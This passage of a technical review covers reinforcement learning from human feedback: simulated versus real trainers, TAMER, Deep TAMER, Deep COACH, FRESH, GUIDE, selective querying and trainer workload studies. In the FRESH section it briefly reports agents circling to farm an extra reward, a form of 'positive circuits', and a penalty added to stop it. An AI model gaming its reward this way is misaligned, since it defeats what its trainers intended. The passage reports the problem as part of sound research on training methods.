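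*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) uses no environment reward, so its system can assess trainers only by comparing them with one another. It gives each trainer a trust score, initially 0.5, of (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2), where a and b measure how often the trainer agreed and disagreed with the group's verdict. If a is 8 and b is 2, trust is 0.75. Close verdicts count for less than clear ones. If the agent repeats a move whose verdict was uncertain, the system may request the trainers' feedback again.

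In a 10-by-10 grid with cliffs, an agent that also used a table got about 90 per cent of the way to the best solution with five simulated trainers, who were right 70 per cent of the time on average. With a single trainer, it got about 70 per cent of the way. Asking after every move took around ten times as many questions as asking again selectively, and generally gave worse results. But when the system never asked again, one wrong verdict could trap the agent in a loop.

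### Asking only when feedback would help

Selective querying is meant to reduce the trainer's work by letting the agent choose when to ask for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. Their method, SPARQ, requests help when performance worsens or stops improving, then must wait before asking again. The trainer supplied the action to take, which is much more informative than approval.

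| When the arm asked | Final success | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of queries compared with constant asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simple task, in which help was useful almost anywhere, and expect SPARQ to do better on harder ones. Their results show that the arm needed less help than constant asking provides, but they don't yet show that SPARQ picks better times to ask than chance.

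An agent can also ask less often when the answers are poor. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), an agent estimated how reliable its adviser was, and learned to ask one that answered at random only about once every three trials. That adviser also suggested actions.

### How real trainers differ

Most of these simulations assume that errors are independent. Suppose a trainer is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the robot follows the majority of seven presses for each move. If the errors are independent, the robot ends up wrong on about 3 per cent of moves. But if the trainer has misunderstood the task and consistently misjudges one move in five, the robot stays wrong on about 20 per cent of moves, however many presses it gets. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), a study of labelling for supervised learning, notes that real errors depend on the person's biases and the difficulty of the item, and are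 often correlated.

Correlated errors also undermine the methods for combining trainers. If most of the trainers in Guo and colleagues' system share a misconception, the system will lower its reliability estimate for the one who is right. A single accuracy estimate per trainer is too simple when a trainer judges some situations well and others badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* suggests, as future work, estimating reliability separately for different situations.

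Accuracy can also change during a session. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe how tired or unmotivated people may give the same answer repeatedly without considering the question. They knew of no study measuring how fatigue affects feedback for reinforcement learning, so anyone simulating it would have had to guess the size of the effect. Simulated silence is usually crude too. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) removes labels at random, whereas many real trainers stay silent mainly when the agent makes a mistake.

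A simulated trainer's feedback may also follow the wrong standard for the algorithm being tested. The trainer in *CANDERE-COACH* criticises every action that its expert wouldn't choose, even if the action improves on the agent's current behaviour. COACH is designed for trainers who praise such improvements.

But a Pac-Man agent in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learned better from real people than from a simulated trainer, as in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017) points out that random errors can be implausible, such as repeatedly advising an agent to walk into a wall. Tests that use random errors may therefore be too harsh.

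Researchers can make simulations more realistic by basing them on recorded behaviour. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) studies how AI agents question people. A language model with a simple prompt did not answer like real people, so the researchers built a simulated person from records of human answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates choices between chatbot responses with a model trained on real human feedback. A model trained on records of people's approval could similarly reproduce their silences and shifting standards. But it would still reflect their reactions to the agents they had watched, and people might react differently to a new agent.

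### Which simulated results to trust

The results on delay and departure are the most likely to hold for real trainers. People react late, and an agent that learns only from approval gets no new feedback once its trainer leaves.

It is also safe to conclude that errors do more damage when feedback is scarce, since independent errors are the easiest kind to average out. Specific tolerances, such as 40 per cent wrong signals, don't carry over, because a consistent misunderstanding could ruin a policy at a much lower error rate. Small differences between algorithms are also unreliable, since a change of settings turned DQN-TAMER's gain into a loss.

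The reduction in trainer effort from selective querying is the least certain result. Simulations count a fixed amount of effort per query, but a person has to keep watching the robot between queries to be able to answer them.

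## Training experiments with people: what agents learned

Experiments with human trainers produce far fewer runs to average than simulations do, but only they can show what people manage to teach. The earliest experiments used agents without deep networks, yet they are still some of the best evidence about trainers who know nothing about machine learning.

### TAMER in Tetris and Mountain Car

When Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, nine people trained it to play Tetris and 19 trained it on Mountain Car. The trainers pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and the researchers told them nothing about how the agent learned. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program.

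In Tetris, an action was the final placement of a falling piece. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could easily judge each placement separately. Each person practised on two agents and then trained a third, which cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game. The table compares this with published results for programs that learned from the game's score.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
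|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The trained agents learned very quickly and then stopped improving, while the best automatic method eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. It is unclear whether the agents' performance was limited by their features or by the trainers' understanding of Tetris.

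In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from environment reward. They tuned one version to do well within three attempts and the other within 20. On average, the human-trained agents beat the first version throughout, and they beat the second for the first five attempts and then matched it. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers without a background in computer science did as well as the other 15, or slightly better.

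### Museum visitors and a Mario player

The largest test of TAMER took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where visitors aged 6 to 72 (209 adults and 352 children) trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) first reported the experiment, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) analyzed it at greater length. The visitors trained without a practice session for up to 15 minutes, often next to relatives who were training their own agents.

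One key sent +1 and another sent −1. Mario could move left, move right or do neither, with or without jumping and sprinting, which gave 12 possible actions. A program gave the agent a description of the two most important objects near Mario, such as a pit or a monster, along with Mario's speed and whether a wall was in the way. The agent did not learn from the screen image. The researchers analysed 498 sessions. They left out people who had misunderstood the instructions or pressed the keys at random, among others, so the results are somewhat better than a designer could expect from the general public.

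The game gave 100 points for finishing a level, 1 for each coin or dead monster, −10 for dying and −0.01 for each time step. The agents' scores rose quickly at first and then fell. Li and colleagues, who watched the sessions, suggest that the visitors' goals changed. Visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns the most points. Many then tried to teach something more complicated, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing, and Mario had to unlearn some of the running. Part of the fall therefore came from visitors teaching behaviour that the score didn't reward.

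The trainer's skill also affected the agent's score. Before the study, the first author trained the agent ten times on the first level, and it averaged 120 points after 12 attempts. An ordinary Sarsa agent needs about 500 attempts to reach that score. The visitors' agents averaged no more than about 60 points at any stage, even though their games could continue past the first level.

The feedback in this study wasn't strictly binary, because a visitor could press a key several times for one action and TAMER added up the presses. Li and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training new agents on the recorded sessions, giving some the summed feedback and others only its sign. Both groups improved and then got worse, but only the agents with summed feedback recovered. A stronger signal seems to help when a trainer wants to reverse something the agent has learned. However, the recorded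 moves came from agents that had learned from the summed feedback, which disadvantages the purely binary version in this comparison.

Of roughly 207,000 key presses in the recordings, 52 per cent were positive, a much smaller majority than in Sophie's Kitchen. The researchers had also told some visitors that the agent would learn from their facial expressions, although it used only the key presses. A neural network later predicted from two seconds of video whether a press was positive or negative. It was right 66 per cent of the time for visitors in the plainest version of the study, and 78 per cent for those who were competing with their companions and deliberately using their faces. In replays of the recorded sessions, an agent learned much more from facial expressions than from random feedback only when the expressions came from the second group.

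Competition itself had less effect. Visitors who could see their companions' scores pressed somewhat more often, but Li and colleagues found no significant difference in how well their agents played in the end. The later analysis found a significant benefit after adjusting for the level each agent usually reached. This is weak evidence, because that level is a result of the training.

### How Deep TAMER learns from a screen

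In both studies, someone had to choose the agent's features by hand. Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game Bowling, where it learns instead from the two most recent screen images, a total of 51,200 numbers.

The agent does most of its learning about how to interpret the screen before a person is involved. It first plays at random to collect images. A network called an *autoencoder* then learns to compress the images into 100 numbers and rebuild them from those numbers. This requires no labels, because the correct output is the original image. The researchers keep the half that compresses images, the *encoder*, and freeze its weights. The trainer's feedback adjusts only a second network, which has about 2,000 weights, far fewer than the encoder. This network takes in the 100 numbers and has one output for each of the game's four actions.

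An autoencoder is trained to rebuild the picture, so it may miss a small object such as a ball, which covers few pixels even if the whole game depends on it. The encoder is also trained only on the kinds of screen that random play produces, so it may represent other screens poorly.

The small network learns by reducing a weighted error:

error = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the trainer's signal, Ĥ(s, a) is the feedback the network predicted for one step, and w is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. The game runs at about 20 steps a second, so Deep TAMER's window of 0.2 to 4 seconds covers 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

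The original TAMER made a single prediction for the whole window. Suppose the window contains two steps, and each is equally likely to be the one the trainer meant. The model predicts 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the trainer sends +1. TAMER averages the predictions to 0.5, which is below 1, so it raises both. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the feedback separately, so it leaves the first unchanged and raises the second.

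The long window suited the game because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. Warnell and colleagues found that agents learned less well with a distribution from earlier work on TAMER, which gives only about 1 per cent of the weight to anything more than two seconds old.

Deep TAMER also stores every signal in a replay buffer, together with the steps it might refer to. The network updates as soon as a new signal arrives, and again every ten steps on a random sample of stored signals. A 15-minute session typically produced about 1,000 signals, and the random samples added about 1,800 updates.

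### Bowling after 15 minutes

Nine people each played two games of Bowling themselves, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. On average, the agents passed the trainers' mean score after seven minutes and matched or beat a professional game tester by the end. Every agent did at least as well as its own trainer, and six of the nine did better.

Nine people trained the original TAMER on the same images, but their agents learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that used the game's score did no better in that time. Published results for such algorithms range from 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training. *FRESH* reports an average of around 180 for Deep TAMER.

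An agent can outplay its trainer at bowling because anyone can see how many pins have fallen, while picking the right position and spinning the ball at the right moment takes practice. Bowling also suits training by human feedback because the trainer sees the result of each throw within seconds, and every frame starts with the same ten pins, so a throw that worked once will probably work again.

Deep TAMER differs from TAMER in its network, its error formula and its use of stored feedback. The experiment shows that these changes work together, but not how much each contributed. For example, a linear model of the screen might have done better if it had also used stored feedback.

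It is also unclear whether Deep TAMER's feedback was binary. Warnell and colleagues define the signal as a number that is larger for stronger approval, but don't specify which values trainers could send. Among later papers, *FRESH* describes the trainers as giving a numerical value, while *GUIDE* describes their feedback as either positive or negative. The result is therefore good evidence that a person's live feedback can train a deep network in minutes, but weaker evidence that binary feedback is enough.

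### How Deep COACH stores and reuses feedback

There is no such doubt about Deep COACH, because its trainers could send only +1, −1 or nothing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the agent saw the three-dimensional world of Minecraft as 84-by-84-pixel images. It too had a frozen encoder, trained on 10,000 images from random play to compress each image into 100 numbers. Feedback adjusted two small layers that turned those numbers into a probability for each action.

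COACH normally keeps one continuous trace of past decisions. Deep COACH cuts the session into *windows*, each made up of a signal and up to ten steps before it. It stores these in a replay buffer and learns from 16 at a time, chosen at random. Within a window, each step counts 35 per cent as much as the one after it, so a decision three steps before the last has about 4 per cent of its influence. In practice, each signal applies to two or three recent decisions.

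Reusing old windows creates a problem, because the agent's policy has changed since it recorded them. Deep COACH stores the probability that the policy gave each action at the time. When it reuses the step, it multiplies the update by an *importance weight*:

importance weight = probability of the action now ÷ probability of the action then

If the robot moved forward when the probability of doing so was 0.4, and that probability is 0.8 under the current policy, the step counts double. If it has dropped to 0.1, the step counts a quarter as much. This weighting corrects for how often the current policy would choose the action, but it doesn't update the trainer's feedback. Someone may have praised a clumsy turn because it was better than the agent's earlier behaviour. The buffer still stores that praise as +1 once the turn is worse than the agent's usual behaviour, when a COACH trainer would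 criticise it.

The Deep COACH agent always takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. This departs from the theory behind importance weights, which requires random choice. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this because an agent that keeps mixing in random moves is hard for a person to judge.

They also wanted the trainer to see a quick response, so Deep COACH adds an *entropy bonus*, which pushes the policy towards giving every action a similar probability. Suppose the policy gives forward a probability of 0.40, left 0.32 and right 0.28. Forward then leads left by only 0.22 in the preference scores of a softmax policy. If each criticism reduced this lead by 0.5, one criticism would make the agent turn left. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the lead would be about 4.6, and the trainer would have to criticise the agent ten times.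 The agent always takes the most probable action, so its behaviour looks decisive even when the probabilities are close.

### Two tasks in Minecraft

In the first task, the agent started at a random place in a room of 10 by 10 squares and had to reach a gold block in the middle. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. It could move forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react.

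Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reliably reached the gold block after a few attempts, but Deep TAMER needed many more signals before its behaviour changed at all. The original COACH, with a linear model on top of the same encoder, sometimes failed to reach the block. On the patrol task, only Deep COACH learned to circle the room steadily. Deep TAMER stopped frequently on its way round.

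Arumugam and colleagues chose the patrol task because it is hard to describe with a simple reward. If a programmer rewarded the agent for being in a corner, it would stay in one corner and keep collecting the reward. Rewarding every clockwise step beside a wall would probably work, but the programmer would have to anticipate that the agent might stop, whereas a trainer can press "bad" on seeing it happen.

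The two trainers had co-written the paper. They did a warm-up run before each recorded one, and had set the learning rate, window length and other parameters through "prolonged but informal tuning". They gave mostly criticism at the start and very little feedback by the end, unlike the players of Sophie's Kitchen, who praised too early and gave more feedback as training went on. Arumugam and colleagues show that fewer than 100 binary signals can be enough when the trainer knows the algorithm well, but they don't claim that most people would succeed. The comparison with Deep TAMER is less certain, because the people training both algorithms had designed one of them.

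### Labels on recorded play

*FRESH* also uses "good" and "bad" labels with deep networks, but people label recordings of the agent's play, which the system can show in slow motion. This removes the problem of delayed feedback. The agent also learns from the game's score, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the labels.

A network with ten outputs, called heads, learns to predict which action the person would consider best. Each head trains on a different random sample of the labels, and disagreement between the heads indicates uncertainty. The agent earns an extra reward of 0.2 for taking the predicted action when the heads agree well enough, and 0.1 for reaching a state that the network confidently predicts to be good.

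People labelled 500 moments of random play for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before the main training began, and added more later. At one label every two seconds, 5,000 labels would take nearly three hours. Only about one label in six was "good", which is unsurprising because the play started out random.

The agents averaged 187 points in Bowling, compared with about 154 for a human expert and 70.5 for a standard deep algorithm. In Skiing, they matched the expert and did better than a policy that simply followed the labels, so learning from the game's score also helped. In Bowling, labels on actions alone worked nearly as well as labels on both actions and states, but the agent learned little from labels on states alone. With a single head instead of ten, the agent scored below the expert, so being able to ignore uncertain predictions mattered.

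*FRESH* also had to deal with agents going in circles to collect the extra reward, a form of the positive circuits that Knox and Stone had described. To prevent this, it penalized agents whenever two successive screens were nearly the same.

### What a continuous signal adds

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few large experiments with deep agents and untrained people. Fifty adults each guided agents for 10 minutes per task by moving a mouse over a window to show how well the agent was doing. The mouse position gave a value between −1 and +1 at every step, so trainers could express mild approval and never had to decide when to press a button. The system assumed that feedback lagged behind the agent's behavior by a fixed two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks. After the 10 minutes, a network that had learned to imitate the person's feedback provided it for another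 10 minutes.

The agents played a modified Bowling game, searched a maze for treasure and chased an opponent through a maze. They also received the environment reward, which in the mazes was −1 for each step and +10 for success. In Bowling, human guidance gave only a slight advantage over the same algorithm without it. In the maze tasks, agents guided by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than the unguided algorithm, and reached that algorithm's final success rate in half the time. Across all 50 people, guided agents beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

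GUIDE outperformed Deep TAMER, but this doesn't show that continuous feedback works better than binary. GUIDE's agent learned from both human feedback and the environment reward, while Deep TAMER's learned only from human feedback. To measure what the continuous signal added, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to test a version of GUIDE with binary feedback.

GUIDE also used a discount factor of 0.99, at which most of Knox and Stone's agents had failed in tasks that ended at the goal. The penalty in the maze tasks probably explains why it worked for GUIDE. Feedback could add at most 1 per step and the penalty took away 1, so no loop could earn more than 0 and finishing was always better. A designer could use the same approach to train a far-sighted agent from approval, as long as the task has an ending that a program can detect.

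The cognitive test results suggest that some people are better trainers than others and that mental rotation is among the best predictors. Zhang and colleagues report a significant link between test results and the agents' performance, but their correlation of 7.522 must be a mistake because correlations can't exceed 1.

Deep TAMER's success at Bowling may also be partly due to how the game is controlled. In the Atari version, an agent has to choose an action 20 times a second. In GUIDE's version, it chooses a starting position, a moment to steer and a direction once per roll, and with these controls an ordinary algorithm learns almost as well as one with human help. Deep TAMER's trainers may have helped partly by connecting a throw with its result a few seconds later, which the simpler controls make unnecessary.

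### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) tries to learn more from a trainer's feedback by converting the ratings given with GUIDE's mouse into comparisons between moments close together in time. Agents trained this way outperformed GUIDE's when the feedback was high quality. A version that pooled many trainers' judgments also performed well when feedback was noisy, and its agents outperformed those trained on expert-designed rewards. These results fit Yu and colleagues' finding that trainers' standards shift. A rating of 0.6 may mean different things early and late in a session, but two ratings given seconds apart probably follow the same standard.

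A trainer can also say how an action should change. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), trainers give hints such as "more to the left". With simulated trainers, agents needed about five times as many binary labels as hints to learn a billiards game equally fast, and almost ten times as many to learn to steer a four-legged robot. Schiavi and colleagues then used hints from a real person to train a navigation policy that ran on a physical robot. They didn't compare hints with binary feedback in that experiment, so the ratios come only from simulated trainers, who always knew the right direction.

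*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 on robots that work near people, with many kinds of feedback. Half were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that human feedback can't produce a good policy by itself, and that robots often need training in simulation first. Deep COACH is a counterexample, but its agent had three actions and moved in a video game, where bumping into walls was harmless.

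They also ran a virtual reality experiment that bears on when to ask for feedback. Forty-four people sorted crates beside a robot and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for how well it kept its distance. The robot didn't learn from this feedback. People who chose when to respond gave 5.2 signals on average, compared with 9.2 for people who answered regular prompts, but the unprompted signals reflected how safe people felt much more accurately. Prompted answers were 93 per cent positive, so an agent trained on them would have learned little except that people approved. The prompts appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The researchers excluded another four people who never gave feedback.

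### What the successes have in common

| Experiment | Trainers | Signal | Agent's choices | What else helped the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Tetris (Knox and Stone) | 9, some non-programmers | Two keys | Where to place a piece | Hand-made features |
| TAMER, Mario (Li and colleagues) | 498 museum visitors | Two keys, presses added up | 12 actions | Hand-made features |
| Deep TAMER (Warnell and colleagues) | 9 | A number, range not stated | 4 actions | Pre-trained encoder |
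| Deep COACH (Arumugam and colleagues) | 2 of the authors | +1 or −1 | 3 actions | Pre-trained encoder |
| *FRESH* | People labelling recordings | "Good" or "bad" | 3 or 4 actions | Game score |
| GUIDE (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 untrained adults | Continuous, −1 to +1 | 2 or 3 continuous values | Environment reward |

In the games where people taught an agent from approval alone, the trainer could see within seconds whether an action had worked. These games therefore didn't test whether myopic learning works when results are delayed, which Knox and Stone had named as a possible problem.

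The agents that learned from a few binary signals had few actions to choose from. By contrast, a robot arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has 2,187 possible movements at every step, and criticism of one gives the agent very little information about the others.

The third common feature is that the agents had help beyond the human feedback. Someone had already chosen the features or trained an encoder, or the agent also learned from a game score. A thousand feedback signals carry too little information to train a network to extract useful features from images, so the successes show that people can teach an agent what they approve of when it already has a representation to build on. Deep TAMER's trainers would have had a much harder job if the random play used to train its encoder had never reached the later parts of the game.

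The samples are too small to rule out frequent failure. Even if one trainer in four were unable to teach Deep TAMER to match them at Bowling, all nine trainers in a sample would still succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Six of the nine agents beat their trainers, but with so few people the true proportion could plausibly be between 30 and 93 per cent.

There is also no case among the following three studies in which ordinary people trained a deep network with binary feedback alone. In the museum study, hundreds of ordinary people gave feedback with two keys, but the agent had no deep network. In GUIDE, 50 ordinary people trained a deep network, but with a continuous signal and an environment reward. Deep COACH trained a deep network from binary feedback alone, but its trainers were two of its designers. The gap between the first author's Mario scores and the museum visitors' scores is a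 reason not to assume that ordinary people would match those designers. Arumugam and colleagues proposed testing this directly by having people without expertise train both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER on several tasks, measuring how easy and satisfying the training was as well as how well the agents performed.

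## Questionnaires and sensors: workload and frustration

### Claims about effort

Designers who expect binary feedback to be easy for the trainer often haven't measured the effort. Guo and colleagues chose it to reduce cognitive load but tested it only with simulated trainers, which have no cognitive load to measure. Coroiu and colleagues also describe binary ratings as fast and low-effort before they report any measurements.

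Designers of richer signals make similar claims. Schiavi and colleagues describe their directional hints as more informative than a rating and still easy to use. *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) lets trainers mark the moments in a clip that explain their preference. Karalus rejected more detailed marking because it would "drastically increase the mental load", but tested the method only with a simulated trainer.

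The number of possible answers doesn't reliably predict how much effort a question takes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating single clips less mentally demanding than choosing between two. A choice has only two possible answers, but the person has to watch both clips and remember the first. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* divides teaching into showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating, and found that cognitive load and perceived usability differed significantly between these types.

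Few researchers measure workload. Of the 20 studies in Coroiu and colleagues' review, five measured cognitive load, usually with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and eight counted how many pieces of feedback people gave. Counts are useful for comparing algorithms that use the same signal, but they are little help in comparing effort between a study where people press a button and one where they steer a robot.

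### Critique compared with advice

Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, compared approval with another way of teaching and asked people how frustrated they were. The 24 participants, who had no expertise in machine learning, each trained two agents to find an injured person in a game and take them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. Participants taught both agents by speaking, and software transcribed their speech.

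One agent used policy shaping, the method behind Advise. Trainers responded to its actions in any words they liked, such as "Good job" or "You're wasting time". A program classified each remark as positive or negative, so the algorithm received a binary signal. The other agent, Newtonian Action Advice, took instructions about where to go next. Its trainers were supposed to use only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

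The second agent is named after Newton's idea that a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. When the trainer says "right", the agent immediately moves right for a set number of steps, unless the trainer gives a new instruction. After those steps, it goes back to choosing its own actions. If it returns to a square where it has received advice, it follows that advice again, and new advice replaces old. A policy-shaping agent responds less visibly, because each remark only changes the probability of a move. Both agents also learned from the game's rewards, using a method without a deep network.

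After training each agent, people rated their frustration from 0 to 10. They also rated how well the agent performed, how intelligent it seemed, how clearly it used their input and how quickly it responded. They rated the advice-taking agent significantly better on all five scales. It also earned more reward and took less time to train, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input. Krening and Feigh (2019) published the experiment as a conference paper with the same title, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

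The amount of input was similar, so the extra frustration didn't come simply from having to speak more often. A more likely reason is that each piece of advice achieved more, because it named the right move instead of only ruling one out. With two pieces of advice from a simulated trainer, the advice-taking agent completed the task in 10 steps on its first attempt. It also learned faster with advice on 20 per cent of steps than the policy-shaping agent did with critique on 98 per cent.

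The comparison may make binary feedback look more frustrating than it is. The program that classified people's remarks was trained on film reviews, so it may have misclassified some comments about a rescue. Software also recognises four direction words more easily than free speech. Letting people give binary feedback with two buttons would have avoided both problems.

Krening suggests that agents that learn from both a person and an environment reward can also frustrate their trainers. The agent may follow the trainer at first and later switch to whatever earns more reward, as Advise does by design. A trainer who watches the agent abandon a move they taught can't easily tell whether it has found something better or is ignoring them.

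### Agents that don't do as they are told

Krening changed the trainer's input and the agent's response at the same time. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, kept the input the same and changed only the response. Their trainers used arrow keys to guide an agent through a Minecraft maze that they could see only in part, so this was advice and not approval. Twenty-four novices took part in the first experiment and 30 in the second, which added water that ended the attempt if the agent entered it. Each person trained four versions of the agent:

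- **One step:** it followed each instruction for one step.
- **Five steps:** it followed each instruction for five steps, unless the trainer interrupted.
- **Delayed:** it stood still for two seconds before following an instruction for one step.
- **Unreliable:** it had a 60 per cent chance of following an instruction.

All but the five-step version used a deep Q-network. In both experiments, people found the unreliable agent much more frustrating than the others. They also rated it less intelligent, harder to understand and slower to respond.

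At the end, participants explained their rankings of the agents in their own words. The table shows how many mentioned each factor in connection with frustration.

| Factor | Maze without water | Maze with water |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent followed advice | 67% | 50% |
| How quickly it responded | 33% | 47% |
| Random behaviour | 33% | 27% |
| Whether its use of advice was clear | 33% | 23% |
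| Needing less instruction | 29% | 13% |
| Effort | 24% | 7% |

People mentioned the agent's behaviour more often than their own effort. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends mainly on whether the agent follows advice, how quickly it responds, how much instruction it needs and how reliable it is.

A delayed response can sometimes be less frustrating, however. In an earlier experiment by Krening and Feigh, trainers could see the whole environment and consistently rated the delayed agent worst. But in the partly hidden maze with water, the delayed agent caused the least frustration of the four, even though it performed worse than the one-step version. The pause may have given people time to decide what to do. Performance alone therefore doesn't determine frustration, though poor performance may have contributed to the dislike of the unreliable agent, which took more steps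 and earned less reward.

In the first experiment, people gave less advice to the agents they trained later in the session, except for the unreliable agent. The decline suggests that they were getting tired or losing interest. A designer who measured engagement by the amount of advice might therefore favour the unreliable agent, which people found most frustrating.

These results are a concern for binary feedback because an agent that learns correctly from approval can still look disobedient. In the earlier example of a COACH robot choosing between east and north, the robot would still repeat a move more than a quarter of the time after the trainer criticised that move once. Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to respond quickly because they thought unresponsive agents would frustrate trainers, but they didn't measure frustration.

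### Prompted and voluntary feedback

Coroiu and colleagues measured workload with NASA-TLX in their virtual reality experiment, in which people gave a robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for keeping its distance. Regular prompts added about four signals per person, but the researchers found no credible difference in workload between the 21 people who received prompts and the 23 who responded when they wanted to. They also found no credible difference in the time people spent on each response.

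Coroiu and colleagues conclude that prompting produces more data without additional effort, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. On their normalised workload scale, the difference between the groups was −0.15, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.78 to 0.48, which includes real differences in either direction. Participants also rated a whole session of up to 15 minutes, in which they wore a headset and sorted crates, so four extra presses would probably have had little effect on their scores. By comparison, Deep TAMER's trainers typically sent about 1,000 signals in a session of that length.

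Prompting also made the feedback less informative, because people who answered prompts approved almost every time, while those who chose when to respond gave a thumbs-up 78 per cent of the time. The robot didn't learn from any of this feedback, so the experiment measured the work of commenting on a robot rather than teaching one, which can involve repeating corrections that the robot has misinterpreted.

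### Workload with richer signals

The eight people in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also rated recorded clips instead of teaching a live agent. They rated 100 clips for each of one or two simulated robots, then completed a version of NASA-TLX with scores from 1 to 7. Mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29, and time pressure averaged 1.71. The lowest average was 1.29, for how insecure people felt, which is only one part of the standard frustration scale.

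Their overall workload score of 2.05 would have been lower without the question about success. People rated their success at 4.86 out of 7, which becomes 3.14 when reversed so that higher means worse. That was the highest score of the six components. They may have been unsure how well they had done because the researchers trained the agents only afterwards, so they couldn't see whether their ratings had worked. The study suggests that judging a hundred short clips isn't very demanding, but it had no comparison group, and its trainers never faced an agent that failed to improve.

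Demonstrations require more work, but how much depends on the task. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), people controlled a robot remotely to demonstrate three tasks. On a 21-point scale, average frustration was 13.1 for stacking a tower, 7.5 for finding objects and 7.3 for laying out laundry. If ratings score low in one study and demonstrations score high in another, the difference may therefore come from the tasks and not the type of feedback.

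*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of teaching drones to defend a simulated airport. Eleven people first controlled all five drones themselves to provide demonstrations, then corrected drones that had already learned the task. They rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration significantly lower when giving corrections, and felt that they performed better. Physical demand didn't differ significantly.

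The study's design probably explains much of this result. Everyone gave demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they made corrections. The drones they corrected were also already competent, whereas during demonstrations they had to do everything themselves. Of the 30 people who agreed to take part, only 11 provided demonstrations and completed the survey. If those who disliked the task most dropped out, the scores would understate the burden. Correcting a trained agent may well be easier than controlling an untrained one, but the study can't show that corrections are easier in general.

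### Stress depends on the agent

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, studied agents whose trainers can take over the controls at any time. Their method, PVP, uses something like a binary signal. When a person takes over, PVP gives the person's action a value of +1 and the action the agent would have taken −1. It then spreads these values to other situations.

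The researchers compared PVP with three other takeover methods (IWR, HG-DAgger and HACO). People rated the agent's compliance, meaning how well it did what they intended, and how stressful it was to train. The stress scale is reversed, so a high score means little stress. The table also shows the share of time a person was in control during a driving test with a keyboard.

| Method | Person in control | Compliance (out of 5) | Stress score (5 = least stress) |
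|---|---|---|---|
| IWR | 79% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 76% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| HACO | 48% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 37% | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Stress followed compliance more closely than it followed the amount of work. People did nearly four-fifths of the driving with IWR, yet they found it almost as relaxed as PVP, with which they drove the least. HACO was the most stressful of the four methods, although it demanded much less driving than IWR.

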